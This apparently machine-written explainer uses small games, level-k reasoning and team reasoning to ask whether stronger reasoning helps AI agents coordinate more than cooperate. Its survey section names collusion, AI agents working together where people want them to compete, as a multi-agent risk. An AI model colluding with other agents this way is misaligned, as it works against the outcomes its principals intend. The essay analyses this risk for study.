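# Whether stronger strategic reasoning helps AI agents coordinate more than it helps them cooperate

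## How does failing to coordinate differ from failing to cooperate?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Game theorists call such a situation a game, anyone who makes a choice in it a player, and the value of a result to a player a payoff. Players can be people, firms, states or AI agents, which are programs, most of them now based on language models, that pursue a goal for a user with little supervision. More and more of these agents trade, negotiate and share resources with one another, and AI safety researchers use game theory to work out how a group of them might fail even when each agent does its own job well.

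Two drivers who meet on a road with no rule about which side to use fail to coordinate if one keeps left and the other keeps right, and they crash even though both want to pass safely. Fishing crews who share a lake fail to cooperate when they empty it because each crew earns more by taking a bigger catch, whatever the others do. Everyday English uses "cooperation" for what is missing in both cases. In the narrow sense that distinguishes them, cooperation means choosing an action that raises the group's total payoff at a cost to oneself, which the fishing crews need to do and the drivers don't.

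In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) think it reasonable to suppose that miscoordination will ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though it may still cause harm in the near term. They are less hopeful about conflict, their word for failures among agents whose goals differ, and about collusion, in which agents work together where people want them to compete. In both cases the agents' goals work against the outcome people want, so greater capability may make things worse. This is an expectation rather than a finding, and it takes up only one sentence and a footnote of the survey. Judging it requires a more exact account of failures to coordinate and failures to cooperate, which a few very small games can supply.

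### Social dilemmas

The best-known small game is the prisoner's dilemma. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). In the payoff table below, one player picks a row and the other a column, at the same time. Each entry gives the row player's points first and the column player's second.

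| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so defecting is the *best response*, the action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other player does. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so defecting is again the best response. An action that does better than the alternatives whatever the other player does is a *dominant* action, and a player who has one does not need to guess what the other will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires players to know only their own payoffs, not the other player's payoffs or even whether the other player is rational.

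CORE Econ's economics textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* recommends finding where a game might settle by putting a dot in every cell where the row player is making a best response and a circle in every cell where the column player is. A cell with both marks is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the dots fall in the bottom row and the circles in the right-hand column, so the only cell with both marks is the one where both players defect and get 1 point each.

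Both players would prefer the top left cell, which gives them 3 points each. Economists say that one outcome *Pareto-dominates* another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none, and here the top left cell is better for both. It is still unstable, because either player can go from 3 points to 5 by switching alone, so players who follow their own interests will leave it.

Cooperating lowers a player's own score but raises the group's total. Against a cooperator, a player who cooperates gives up 2 points (3 instead of 5) and gives the other player 3 (3 instead of 0). Against a defector, the player gives up 1 point and gives the other player 4. Other numbers would work too, provided they kept the same order, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for joint cooperation (3), the punishment for joint defection (1), and the "sucker" payoff of a lone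 cooperator (0).

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for testing language models, includes a military version. Two rival states must each decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones or press ahead. If only one presses ahead, it gains a decisive military edge and the other gets the worst possible result. If both press ahead, the resulting arms race leaves them worse off than if both had accepted limits.

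For larger groups the standard model is the public goods game. Each of $n$ players starts with an endowment $E$ and puts some part of it, $c_i$, into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by $m$ and shares it out equally, no matter who put in how much. Player $i$ ends up with

$$\text{payoff}_i = E - c_i + \frac{m}{n}\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n).$$

A player who contributes one more unit gets $m/n$ of a unit back. If $m$ is smaller than $n$, the player loses by contributing, so contributing nothing is the dominant action. If $m$ is larger than 1, each unit contributed raises the group's total payoff, so everyone is better off when all contribute than when nobody does. The game is a dilemma when both conditions hold ($1 < m < n$).

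CORE Econ gives the example of four farmers and an irrigation system. Contributing costs a farmer $10 and benefits each of the four by $8, so $m$ is 3.2 and $m/n$ is 0.8. If the other three contribute, a farmer named Kim gains $22 by contributing and $24 by staying out. If none of them does, she loses $2 by contributing and breaks even by staying out. She is always $2 better off staying out, but if all four farmers reason this way, they get nothing, when they could have gained $22 each by all contributing. Games like this one and the prisoner's dilemma are called *social dilemmas*.

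### Coordination problems

A coordination problem has several stable outcomes, and players do well only if their choices fit together. The simplest example is pure matching, in which two players each win a point if they pick the same option.

| Pure matching | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dots and circles now meet in two cells. Once the players are in either cell, neither has a reason to leave. Getting there is difficult because the players can't tell from the payoffs which side to choose. If they pick at random, they match half the time, or one time in ten if there are ten options. If they cannot talk, they have to rely on a shared convention or on a *focal point*, an option that both pick because it stands out. Conventions only help players who have the same one. When Hammond and colleagues paired a language model trained on American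 rules for making way for emergency vehicles with one trained on Indian rules, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations.

In the battle of the sexes, the players still want to match but disagree about which option to match on. In the traditional story, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers the football and the other prefers the cinema.

| Battle of the sexes | Football | Cinema |
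|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Cinema** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Again there are two equilibria, and neither is better for both players. Each would rather give way and get 7 than miss the other and get 0, but they miss each other if both insist on their favourite or both give way. If each tosses a coin, they meet half the time and average 4.25 points each, less than the 7 that the player who gives way gets at either equilibrium. Their interests conflict over which good outcome to have, but once they have settled on one, neither gains by backing out.

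The stag hunt is harder to classify as a coordination or a cooperation problem. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A lone hare hunter does a little better than each of two hunters competing for the same hares. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, counts this variation as the same game so long as the effect is small. Each player's best response is to match the partner. Hunting stag earns 4 points rather than 3 if the partner hunts stag, and hunting hare earns 2 rather than 0 if the partner hunts hare. Both matching outcomes are therefore equilibria. The stag equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* because it gives every player more points than the hare equilibrium.

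In a stag hunt, there is no temptation to exploit a partner, because someone who is sure the other will hunt stag loses a point by hunting hare. The obstacle is doubt about what the partner will do. If $p$ is the chance that the partner hunts stag, then stag is worth $4p$ points and hare is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$, so stag is the better choice only when $p$ is above two thirds. When the partner is equally likely to do either, stag is worth 2 points and hare 2.5, which makes hare the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. Skyrms describes players pulled one way by mutual benefit and the other way by personal risk, who need "a measure of trust" to reach the better equilibrium. Larger groups need more trust. If a hunt requires ten people and each of the other nine independently has a 90% chance of turning up, all nine turn up only about 39% of the time.

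Hunting stag is never cooperation in the narrow sense, though many writers call it the "cooperative" move and some class the stag hunt as a social dilemma. Joining a partner who hunts stag raises the total, but the player who joins also gains, so there is no sacrifice. Hunting stag while the partner hunts hares does lose the player points, but it also lowers the total from 4 points to 3. Cobben and colleagues likewise put the stag hunt, the battle of the sexes and pure matching among games with aligned incentives, and the prisoner's dilemma among games with conflicting ones. A high rate of stag hunting in an experiment is therefore evidence of confidence in the partner, but little evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice.

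### Goodwill and foresight

In all three coordination games, the outcome the players would be glad to reach is already stable, so nobody has to be held to it, whereas in the social dilemmas it is unstable even if the players agree on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics therefore think the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of how rational agents come to cooperate, because the problem has no solution as long as the game has those payoffs. Solving it requires changing the game, for instance by adding later rounds in which players can respond to a defection.

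If both players value the total number of points instead of their own, the prisoner's dilemma disappears but coordination problems remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is then worth 6 points against 5 for defecting if the other player cooperates, and 5 against 2 if the other defects, so cooperating is the dominant action. In the stag hunt, two stag hunters have a total of 8 points, two hare hunters have 4, and a mismatched pair has 3, so a player who expects the other to hunt hare should still hunt hare. Valuing the total does make the stag hunt easier, since the chance of a stag-hunting partner now has to exceed only one sixth. The battle of the sexes becomes a pure matching problem, because meeting at either place is worth 17 points and the payoffs give no reason to choose one over the other.

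If one of two selfish players can foresee exactly what the other will do, that player can always match in pure matching and the battle of the sexes, which solves the problem. Foresight doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best response either way. In the stag hunt, it helps only partly. It keeps a player from hunting stag alone, but a player who foresees that the other will hunt hare will hunt hare too, and the pair ends up at the worse equilibrium. Reasoning about others, if it works, provides foresight, so one might expect it to help with coordination more than with cooperation.

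Goodwill also complicates experiments. In the theory, payoffs stand for everything a player values, but an experimenter controls only the points or the money. Human subjects often care what the others receive, as CORE Econ notes, and a language model may act as if it did. A model that cooperates in the game in the table above may have misread the game, or it may have understood it and given some weight to the other player's points.

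### What "stronger reasoning" can mean

Hammond and colleagues' expectation is narrower in one respect than the version people tend to repeat. They strictly define common-interest settings as those in which agents have identical preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win or lose a prize together. Of the games above, only pure matching qualifies. Under the same strict definitions, two hare hunters would be in "conflict", since both could be better off. But they also allow that miscoordination can occur where interests overlap a good deal without being identical, as in the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes. If stronger systems did better at pure matching but no better at the stag hunt, that would be consistent with the strict version of the claim but would count against the looser one.

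The other half of the claim, that systems get stronger, is even vaguer. Hammond and colleagues refer to general capabilities and give communication and reasoning about others as examples. Experimenters have measured at least three different things under labels like these.

*Reasoning depth* is the number of steps a player takes in working out what others will do, given what they think the player will do. In a stag hunt, a hunter who asks what the partner will probably do has taken one step, and a hunter who also asks what the partner expects the hunter to do has taken two. Economists count these steps with the level-k model.

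*Reasoning effort* is how much text a language model may or must generate before it answers. It matters most for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length first. More effort does not necessarily mean deeper reasoning about other players. A model can generate pages of calculations about the stag hunt without reasoning about what its partner expects. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can find the dominant action without any theory of the other player, so a model's defection is almost no evidence of how deeply it reasons about others.

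*General capability* is how well a system does across many kinds of task. Researchers usually have to approximate it with benchmark scores, model size or release date, and Cobben and colleagues found no clear monotonic relationship between the usual proxies and how well groups of models did. A more capable model also differs from a weaker one in many ways at once. If it chooses to hunt stag more often, it may be better at predicting its partner, it may have worked on the problem for longer, or it may simply have been trained on more text about Rousseau's stag hunt.

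## What does deeper reasoning change in each kind of game, in theory?

Reasoning depth is the only kind of "stronger reasoning" with an exact theory. In the *level-k model*, a level-0 player ignores the other players and either picks at random or takes whichever option stands out. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and makes the best response. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

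Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) replace that assumption with a milder one in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. In their *cognitive hierarchy*, a player who takes $k$ steps thinks that the others are spread over all the lower levels, from 0 to $k-1$, and gets their relative proportions right. They also assume that the number of steps players take follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on its average. With an average of 1.5 steps, which fits the data from many games, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher.

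The two versions can give different answers. Suppose each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players guess at random and average 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33. In the level-k model, a level-2 player guesses two thirds of 33, or 22. In the cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, and guesses about 27. In both versions, no player considers that another might be reasoning just as deeply.

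### Games in which one step settles everything

In the prisoner's dilemma, a level-1 player expects a partner who chooses at random, so cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3. A level-2 player expects a partner who defects, so cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Every higher level makes the same comparison as level 2, so all players from level 1 up defect. They also contribute nothing in the public goods game, where that is the dominant action. Reasoning beyond level 1 therefore doesn't change what a player does in either game.

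Further reasoning also changes nothing in the stag hunt, although that game has an equilibrium both players would be happy with. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above two thirds. A random partner does so half the time, so the level-1 player hunts hare. The level-2 player expects this and hunts hare too, as does every player at a higher level.

If the payoff for jointly catching a stag rises from 4 points to 6, hunting stag earns an average of 3 points against a random partner, while hunting hare still earns 2.5. Every player from level 1 up therefore hunts stag. They all switch from hare to stag at the same payoff, 5 points.

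Camerer and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that players at some level choose an action that is an equilibrium when everybody chooses it. Players one level up expect the same mix of partners, plus some who choose that action. The action is the best response to both groups, so they choose it too, as does every level above them. In a symmetric game with two actions and two such equilibria, all higher levels therefore make the same choice as the level-1 player. That player expects the partner to choose each action with equal probability, so the result is always the risk-dominant equilibrium, which they report people tend to play in a wide range of experiments.

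The same reasoning explains why larger groups do worse. In another of their examples, each hunter earns 1 if everyone hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 0 if anyone does not, and a hare hunter earns a safe amount $x$. With one partner who chooses at random, the chance that everyone else hunts stag is 50%, so a level-1 player hunts stag if $x$ is below 0.5. With two such partners, the chance is 25%, so $x$ has to be below 0.25. If the hare is worth 0.4 and players in both group sizes take 1.5 steps of reasoning on average, the model predicts that 89% of players hunt stag in pairs and 89% hunt hare in groups of three.

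The number of hunters needed to catch the stag also matters. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of language models play a stag hunt in which stag pays 4 points if enough players choose it and 0 if not, while hare always pays 2. Suppose a player expects the other four to choose at random. If three of the five players must choose stag, her hunt has an 11 in 16 chance of success, so stag is worth 2.75 points on average. If all five must choose it, the chance is 1 in 16 and stag is worth 0.25 points. Players at level 1 and above would choose stag when three hunters are needed and hare when all five are.

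In a pure matching game, a level-1 player has no reason to prefer either option if level-0 players choose at random, because each option then matches half the time. If level-0 players lean even slightly towards an option that stands out, level-1 players pick that option, and so do players at every higher level. Two such players then match every time, provided they agree on which option stands out. If one expects people to go left and the other expects them to go right, they fail to match however deeply they reason.

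### Games in which the steps go round in circles

In the battle of the sexes, a player scores 10 points for meeting at their own favourite place, 7 for meeting at the other player's, and 0 for not meeting. Against a partner who chooses at random, insisting on the favourite earns 5 points on average and giving way earns 3.5, so level-1 players insist. Level-2 players expect their partner to insist, so they give way. Level-3 players expect their partner to give way, so they insist, and the choice keeps alternating at each higher level.

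If two players reason at the same depth, from level 1 up, they always fail to coordinate, because either both insist or both give way. Two level-0 players, who toss coins, do better. If one player reasons one level deeper than the other, one insists and the other gives way, so they coordinate. When both players insist, adding one step to both players' reasoning makes both give way, and they still get nothing, whereas adding it to only one player's reasoning lets them coordinate.

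The cognitive hierarchy model weakens this effect but does not remove it. When players reason 1.5 steps deep on average, level-1 players still insist, level-2 players give way and level-3 players insist again. About 59% of the population insists overall, and two players chosen at random meet about 49% of the time, almost the same as the 50% they would get by tossing coins.

In *Coordination and Sophistication*, Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022) turn this into a theory of when people coordinate. In their model thinking takes effort, and a player stops when another step no longer seems worth it. If two players regard each other as equals, each acts on their own conclusion, and they coordinate only by luck. If they agree that one of them is less sophisticated, that player still acts on their own conclusion. The other player believes they have thought further, and responds to the conclusion the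 less sophisticated player probably reached. When both care enough about their favourites, the less sophisticated player tends to stop at their own favourite and both players choose it, so a reputation for sophistication is a disadvantage.

The more sophisticated player isn't always at a disadvantage. In a variant where both players lose points if both insist on their own favourite, the same model predicts that they will coordinate on the more sophisticated player's favourite. In a laboratory test, Alaoui and colleagues labelled subjects high or low based on their scores on a test of strategic sophistication. Subjects with different labels coordinated more often than subjects with the same label, and in the ordinary battle of the sexes the additional coordination was on the low scorer's favourite. The theory requires only that players agree about who is more sophisticated, even if they are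 wrong. Two copies of the same language model that know they are copies have no difference in sophistication to help them coordinate.

### Dilemmas that unravel one step at a time

The prisoner's dilemma makes depth look harmless to cooperation, because the first step does all the damage. In the traveller's dilemma, the damage is spread out. An airline has lost identical souvenirs belonging to two travellers and asks each of them to name a price. If they name the same price, both get it. Otherwise the airline starts from the lower price, and pays $2 more than that to the traveller who named it and $2 less to the other. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a small version with prices from $2 to $5 to test language models. One traveller's payoffs look like this:

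| Own price | Other names $2 | Other names $3 | Other names $4 | Other names $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **$3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **$4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **$5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose that a level-0 traveller names the highest price, $5, and each higher level names the best response to the level below. The best response to $5 is $4, which earns $6. The best response to $4 is $3, and the best response to either $3 or $2 is $2. In *self-play*, where a player meets a copy of itself, each extra level of reasoning up to level 3 therefore lowers both players' payoffs by $1. Level-0 travellers get $5 each, level-1 travellers $4, level-2 travellers $3, and everyone from level 3 up gets $2.

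Game theorists reach the same end point by crossing out bad actions. Naming $4 never does worse than naming $5 and sometimes does better, so a rational traveller won't name $5. With $5 gone, the same is true of $3 compared with $4, and then of $2 compared with $3. Tewolde and colleagues note that to reach $2 this way, each traveller must be rational, know that the other is rational, know that the other knows it, and so on.

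Cooperation unravels slowly only because level 0 is assumed to name the highest price. A level-1 traveller who expects a random price instead names the lowest, $2, which earns $3.50 on average, compared with $3.25 for naming $3 and less for anything higher. Experimenters who want to test whether deeper reasoning erodes cooperation gradually therefore need to know how players expect an unthinking opponent to choose.

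Tewolde and colleagues also use a trust game, which takes two steps of reasoning. An investor and a partner choose at the same time. If the investor invests and the partner shares the returns, both get 10 points. If the partner keeps the returns, the investor gets 0 and the partner 20. An investor who doesn't invest gets 6 points if the partner chose to share and 4 if the partner chose to keep. Keeping is always better for the partner. An investor who expects the partner to choose at random is indifferent, since both actions are worth 5 points on average. An investor who thinks one step further expects the partner to keep the returns and doesn't invest, so both end up with 4 points.

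The table below compares self-play payoffs per player. Level-0 players choose at random in every game except the traveller's dilemma, where they name $5.

| Game | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt, joint stag worth 4 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag hunt, joint stag worth 6 | 2.75 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
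| Battle of the sexes | 4.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Values rise in only one row, because of the payoffs. The first step of reasoning worsens results in the two coordination games with the original payoffs, just as it does in the dilemmas.

Players' beliefs about one another's depth of reasoning can matter as much as depth itself. In the cognitive hierarchy model with an average of 1.5 steps, a level-2 traveller names $3, as in the level-k model. A level-3 traveller still expects most others to name $4 or $5 and also names $3, as does every traveller at a higher level. The undercutting stops a dollar above the minimum claim because deep reasoners expect many others to be shallow.

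A traveller in this population who reasoned as in the level-k model, assuming that everyone else was just one step behind, might name $2 and average $4.00, less than the $4.12 averaged by those naming $3. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that when players misjudge the mix of opponents they face, the deepest reasoners can do worse than moderate ones, even though they make no mistakes in their reasoning. The paper treats the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models as extreme cases of a single formula, in which a number between 0 and 1 controls how far players overestimate the share of opponents close to their own depth. At one end, players judge the mix correctly, as in the cognitive hierarchy. Towards the other, they see only the level just below theirs, as in the level-k model.

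### Why equilibrium reasoning does not find the better equilibrium

Level-k players can look like a poor test of the claim, since at least one of them is always wrong about another. But the standard theory gives players no reason to hunt the stag even when they are perfectly rational and know that they all are.

The difficulty is easiest to see in a game that the economist Michael Bacharach named Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 points each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Nearly everyone who plays it chooses High. But High is the better choice only for a player who expects the partner to choose High, and the partner is in the same position. Gold and Colman (2018) explain in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that neither player can conclude they should choose High only from the assumption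 that both are rational and know it. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are equilibria, and standard theory has no way to rank them.

A level-1 player chooses High in Hi-Lo because, against a partner who tosses a coin, High earns 1 point on average and Low earns half a point. Players at every higher level also choose High because they expect their partner to. Gold and Colman accept that people may reason this way but reject it as an account of what is rational. If the argument for High were sound, a rational partner would follow it too and be certain to choose High, which contradicts the assumption that the partner is equally likely to choose High or Low.

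John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whose 1988 book on equilibrium selection defined risk dominance mathematically, tried to settle the matter by adding an axiom that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. The axiom assumes the answer people want instead of deriving it, and they admitted that it was a stopgap.

Robert Aumann then showed that even an agreement to hunt stag may provide little assurance. In his version of the stag hunt, two stag hunters get 9 points each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, a lone hare hunter gets 8, and two hare hunters get 7 each. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the probability that the partner does so is above seven eighths. A partner who plans to hunt hare would still promise to hunt stag, because a hare hunter gets 8 points if the other player hunts stag and 7 if not. The promise therefore adds no information beyond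 the payoffs. The stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 has the same feature, since a hare hunter gets 3 with a stag-hunting partner and 2 without. Harsanyi found Aumann's argument convincing and gave up the axiom.

This result is strong for perfectly selfish players but weaker for others, because it leaves out any dislike of breaking a promise, and a hare hunter gains only one point by lying. Still, it counts against the idea that very capable agents would reach the better equilibrium just because they are rational and can talk.

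Bacharach and Robert Sugden have a different answer, *team reasoning*. A team reasoner works out what would be best for the pair and then does their own part of it, whereas an ordinary player decides what to do based on what the other will probably do. In Hi-Lo, the pair does best if both choose High, so each chooses High. In the stag hunt, each hunts stag for the same reason. Team reasoning avoids the circle because it doesn't start from a prediction about the partner.

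Goodwill alone can't do this. In Hi-Lo both players always get the same number of points, so a pair of perfect altruists faces the same payoff table as a pair of egoists. Team reasoning changes who makes the choice as well as what they value.

Team reasoning also applies to the prisoner's dilemma, where it recommends cooperating because joint cooperation gives the pair the highest total, 6 points. Bacharach and Sugden disagree about whether to cooperate when the other player may defect. On Bacharach's theory, someone who identifies with the pair may cooperate even if the other player is certain to defect, because the pair gets 5 points if one player cooperates and only 2 if neither does. Sugden's team reasoners cooperate only if they have some assurance that the others will too, and they never deliberately accept a loss for the team.

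If a more capable system hunts stag because it has started to reason as part of a team, it may well start cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma too, and coordination and cooperation would then improve together. But the theory doesn't imply that a better reasoner is more likely to be a team reasoner. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show it is rational to identify with a group, and think the case for doing so has to rest on morality. Bacharach thought that whether a player identifies with a group is a matter of psychology and depends on how the player happens to see the situation.

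### When more reasoning destroys coordination

In one game, players who reason to unlimited depth always fail to coordinate, while players who reason to a limited depth can succeed. Rubinstein devised the game in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) as a puzzle about *common knowledge*. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, tells it as a story about two generals. The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the enemy is weak and both generals attack, each gets 1 point. A general who attacks alone, or who attacks a strong enemy, loses 2 points, and a general who doesn't attack gets 0. Only the first general learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, and only then, the first general's computer automatically emails the second general's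 computer. The second computer sends back a confirmation, the first confirms that, and so on. Each email has a small chance of getting lost, say 10%, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each general sees only how many emails their own computer has sent.

If the generals had common knowledge that the enemy was weak, attacking together would be an equilibrium. With the emails, they never attack, however many arrive. The argument goes up one email at a time:

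- A first general whose computer has sent nothing knows that the enemy is strong, and doesn't attack.
- A second general who has received nothing thinks that the enemy is probably strong, with a chance of about 91%. The alternative is that the first email went missing. The second general doesn't attack either.
- A first general who has sent one email and received no confirmation knows that the enemy is weak. But either the email went missing or the confirmation did, and the email is slightly more likely to be the culprit (53% to 47%), because the confirmation could go missing only if the email had arrived. If the email went missing, the second general will not attack. Attacking is therefore worth at most $0.47 \times 1 - 0.53 \times 2$, or about $-0.58$ points.
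- A second general who has received one email and heard no more goes through the same calculation about the first general, and so does the first general after two emails, and so on without end.

After twenty emails, both generals know that the enemy is weak, know that the other knows it, and so on through many levels, but the theory predicts that they still stay in camp. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this prediction as discontinuous because it differs completely between common knowledge and knowledge arbitrarily close to it. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way, and suspected that the problem was the endless induction, which people don't carry out.

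Strzalecki works out what happens when the generals reason to a limited depth. If level-0 generals always attack, then in the level-k model a first general at level $k$ attacks if their computer has sent more than $k/2$ emails, and a second general attacks after more than $(k-1)/2$. A first general at level 2 needs two emails, one at level 10 needs six, and one at level 100 needs fifty-one. Limited depth makes coordination possible, but each extra step of reasoning makes it harder, and as depth goes to infinity, no number of emails is enough.

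The cognitive hierarchy model gives a more hopeful result. Strzalecki proves that if deep reasoners still think it likely enough that the other general is much shallower, everyone attacks after a fixed number of emails, however deeply they reason. With an average depth of 1.5 steps and a 10% chance of losing each email, that number is two. A first general at level 3 or above won't attack after sending only one email, because too many second generals wait for that email before attacking. But a second general who has received an email attacks at every depth, since most first generals are shallow enough to attack after sending one. A first general who has sent two emails knows that the other received at least one, and so attacks.

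Coordination survives in this model even if up to a third of the generals can reason without limit, as long as they know how many others can't. An unlimited reasoner who expects mostly limited partners attacks alongside them. Coordination breaks down when unlimited reasoners expect to meet only one another, so the failure comes more from players' beliefs about others' depth of reasoning than from their own depth. The result also depends on how level-0 generals behave, since nobody attacks if they never do.

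Strzalecki mentions a laboratory version in which, at first, every subject who had seen six or more messages attacked. As the subjects played more rounds, they needed more messages before they would attack, until the number passed the maximum the experiment allowed. They may have started to reason more deeply, or come to expect deeper reasoning from the others.

The puzzle also has a solution that doesn't require players to reason shallowly. The computers send confirmations automatically, but Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, let players choose whether to send messages, at a cost. In one equilibrium, only one message is sent, and both players act on it whenever it arrives. Strong reasoners who can decide how much confirmation is enough therefore don't have to keep asking for more.

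Shallow reasoning can sometimes be riskier than deeper reasoning. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments with 802 people, using a game in which players could never have common knowledge and failed attempts to coordinate carried a large penalty. People tried to coordinate anyway, even when they shared only the shallowest levels of knowledge. A player who stops reasoning early can coordinate with another who does the same, but may also incur a penalty that one more step of reasoning would have revealed.

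### How repetition turns a dilemma into a coordination problem

Rubinstein compared his puzzle with another well-known case of endless induction, the prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. Suppose two players know they will play ten rounds, and level-0 players use a *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting. A level-1 player cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when nobody can retaliate. A level-2 player expects this and defects from the ninth round on. As in the traveller's dilemma, deeper reasoning erodes cooperation. Each extra level brings the first defection forward by a round and lowers each player's score in self-play by 2 points, from 30 at level 0 to 10 at level 10.

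That changes if the players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and that the partner uses a grim trigger. Write $T$, $R$ and $P$ for the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs. A player who always cooperates gets $R$ in every round, and the expected number of rounds is $1/(1-\delta)$. A player who defects at once gets $T$ now and $P$ in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

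$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and collecting the terms in $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The top of the fraction is what a player gains by defecting once, and the bottom is the temptation payoff minus the punishment payoff. With payoffs of 5 for temptation, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for punishment, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one half. A player who isn't tempted to defect in the first round isn't tempted later either, because the expected future is the same in every round.

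Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that anyone cooperates. If the partner always defects, the best response is to always defect as well, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, treat the repeated game as a choice between these two strategies. With a three-in-four chance of another round, the expected totals are:

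| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Always defect** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt. Matching the partner is always the best response, and both players prefer the top left cell. A player who thinks the partner will use the grim trigger with probability above one fifth should use it too. In this simplified game, where level-0 players choose between the two strategies by coin toss, all players from level 1 up cooperate.

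The required confidence rises quickly as another round becomes less likely. If the chance of another round is 60%, a player has to be at least 50% sure that the partner will cooperate. If the chance is 50%, the player has to be certain. When the chance is between 50% and 60%, cooperation is an equilibrium but always defecting is the safer choice, so level-k players defect however deeply they reason. Theorists who check only whether cooperation *can* be an equilibrium will therefore overestimate how much players cooperate.

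People's behaviour fits this picture well. Vespa and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 996 participants in 18 variants of the game. Cooperation was consistently low wherever always defecting was risk dominant. Where the grim trigger was risk dominant, people cooperated more when it required less confidence in the other player. Players in larger groups need more confidence in each other, as in the stag hunt. In one game that Vespa and colleagues designed, a player in a pair has to believe the other is at least 33% likely to cooperate, while a player in a group of four has to believe each of the others is at least 69% likely to.

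They also tested whether doubt about the other players was what held people back. They let players chat before a game in which people almost never kept up cooperation beyond the first round (less than 1% of choices). Cooperation rose to 95% in the first round and 80% in later ones. When the researchers shortened the game's expected length until cooperation was only barely an equilibrium, chatting no longer led to successful cooperation. Talk helped people reach an equilibrium that the incentives already supported, as one would expect in a coordination problem. It also helped much more than Aumann's argument would suggest.

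Repeated play, mediators who act on players' behalf, and enforceable contracts can all make cooperation stable. Whether a game is a cooperation problem therefore depends on the conditions under which it is played. Two agents who would defect if they met only once may face a coordination problem if they expect to keep meeting.

### How much of the claim theory supports

In theory, stronger reasoning doesn't help players cooperate in social dilemmas they face only once. It doesn't change the outcome where defecting is the dominant strategy, and it reduces cooperation where each further step of reasoning favors cooperating less. In dilemmas that repeat with no fixed end, a strong reasoner has good reason to cooperate with a partner who is likely to do the same, and the remaining obstacle is doubt about whether the partner will.

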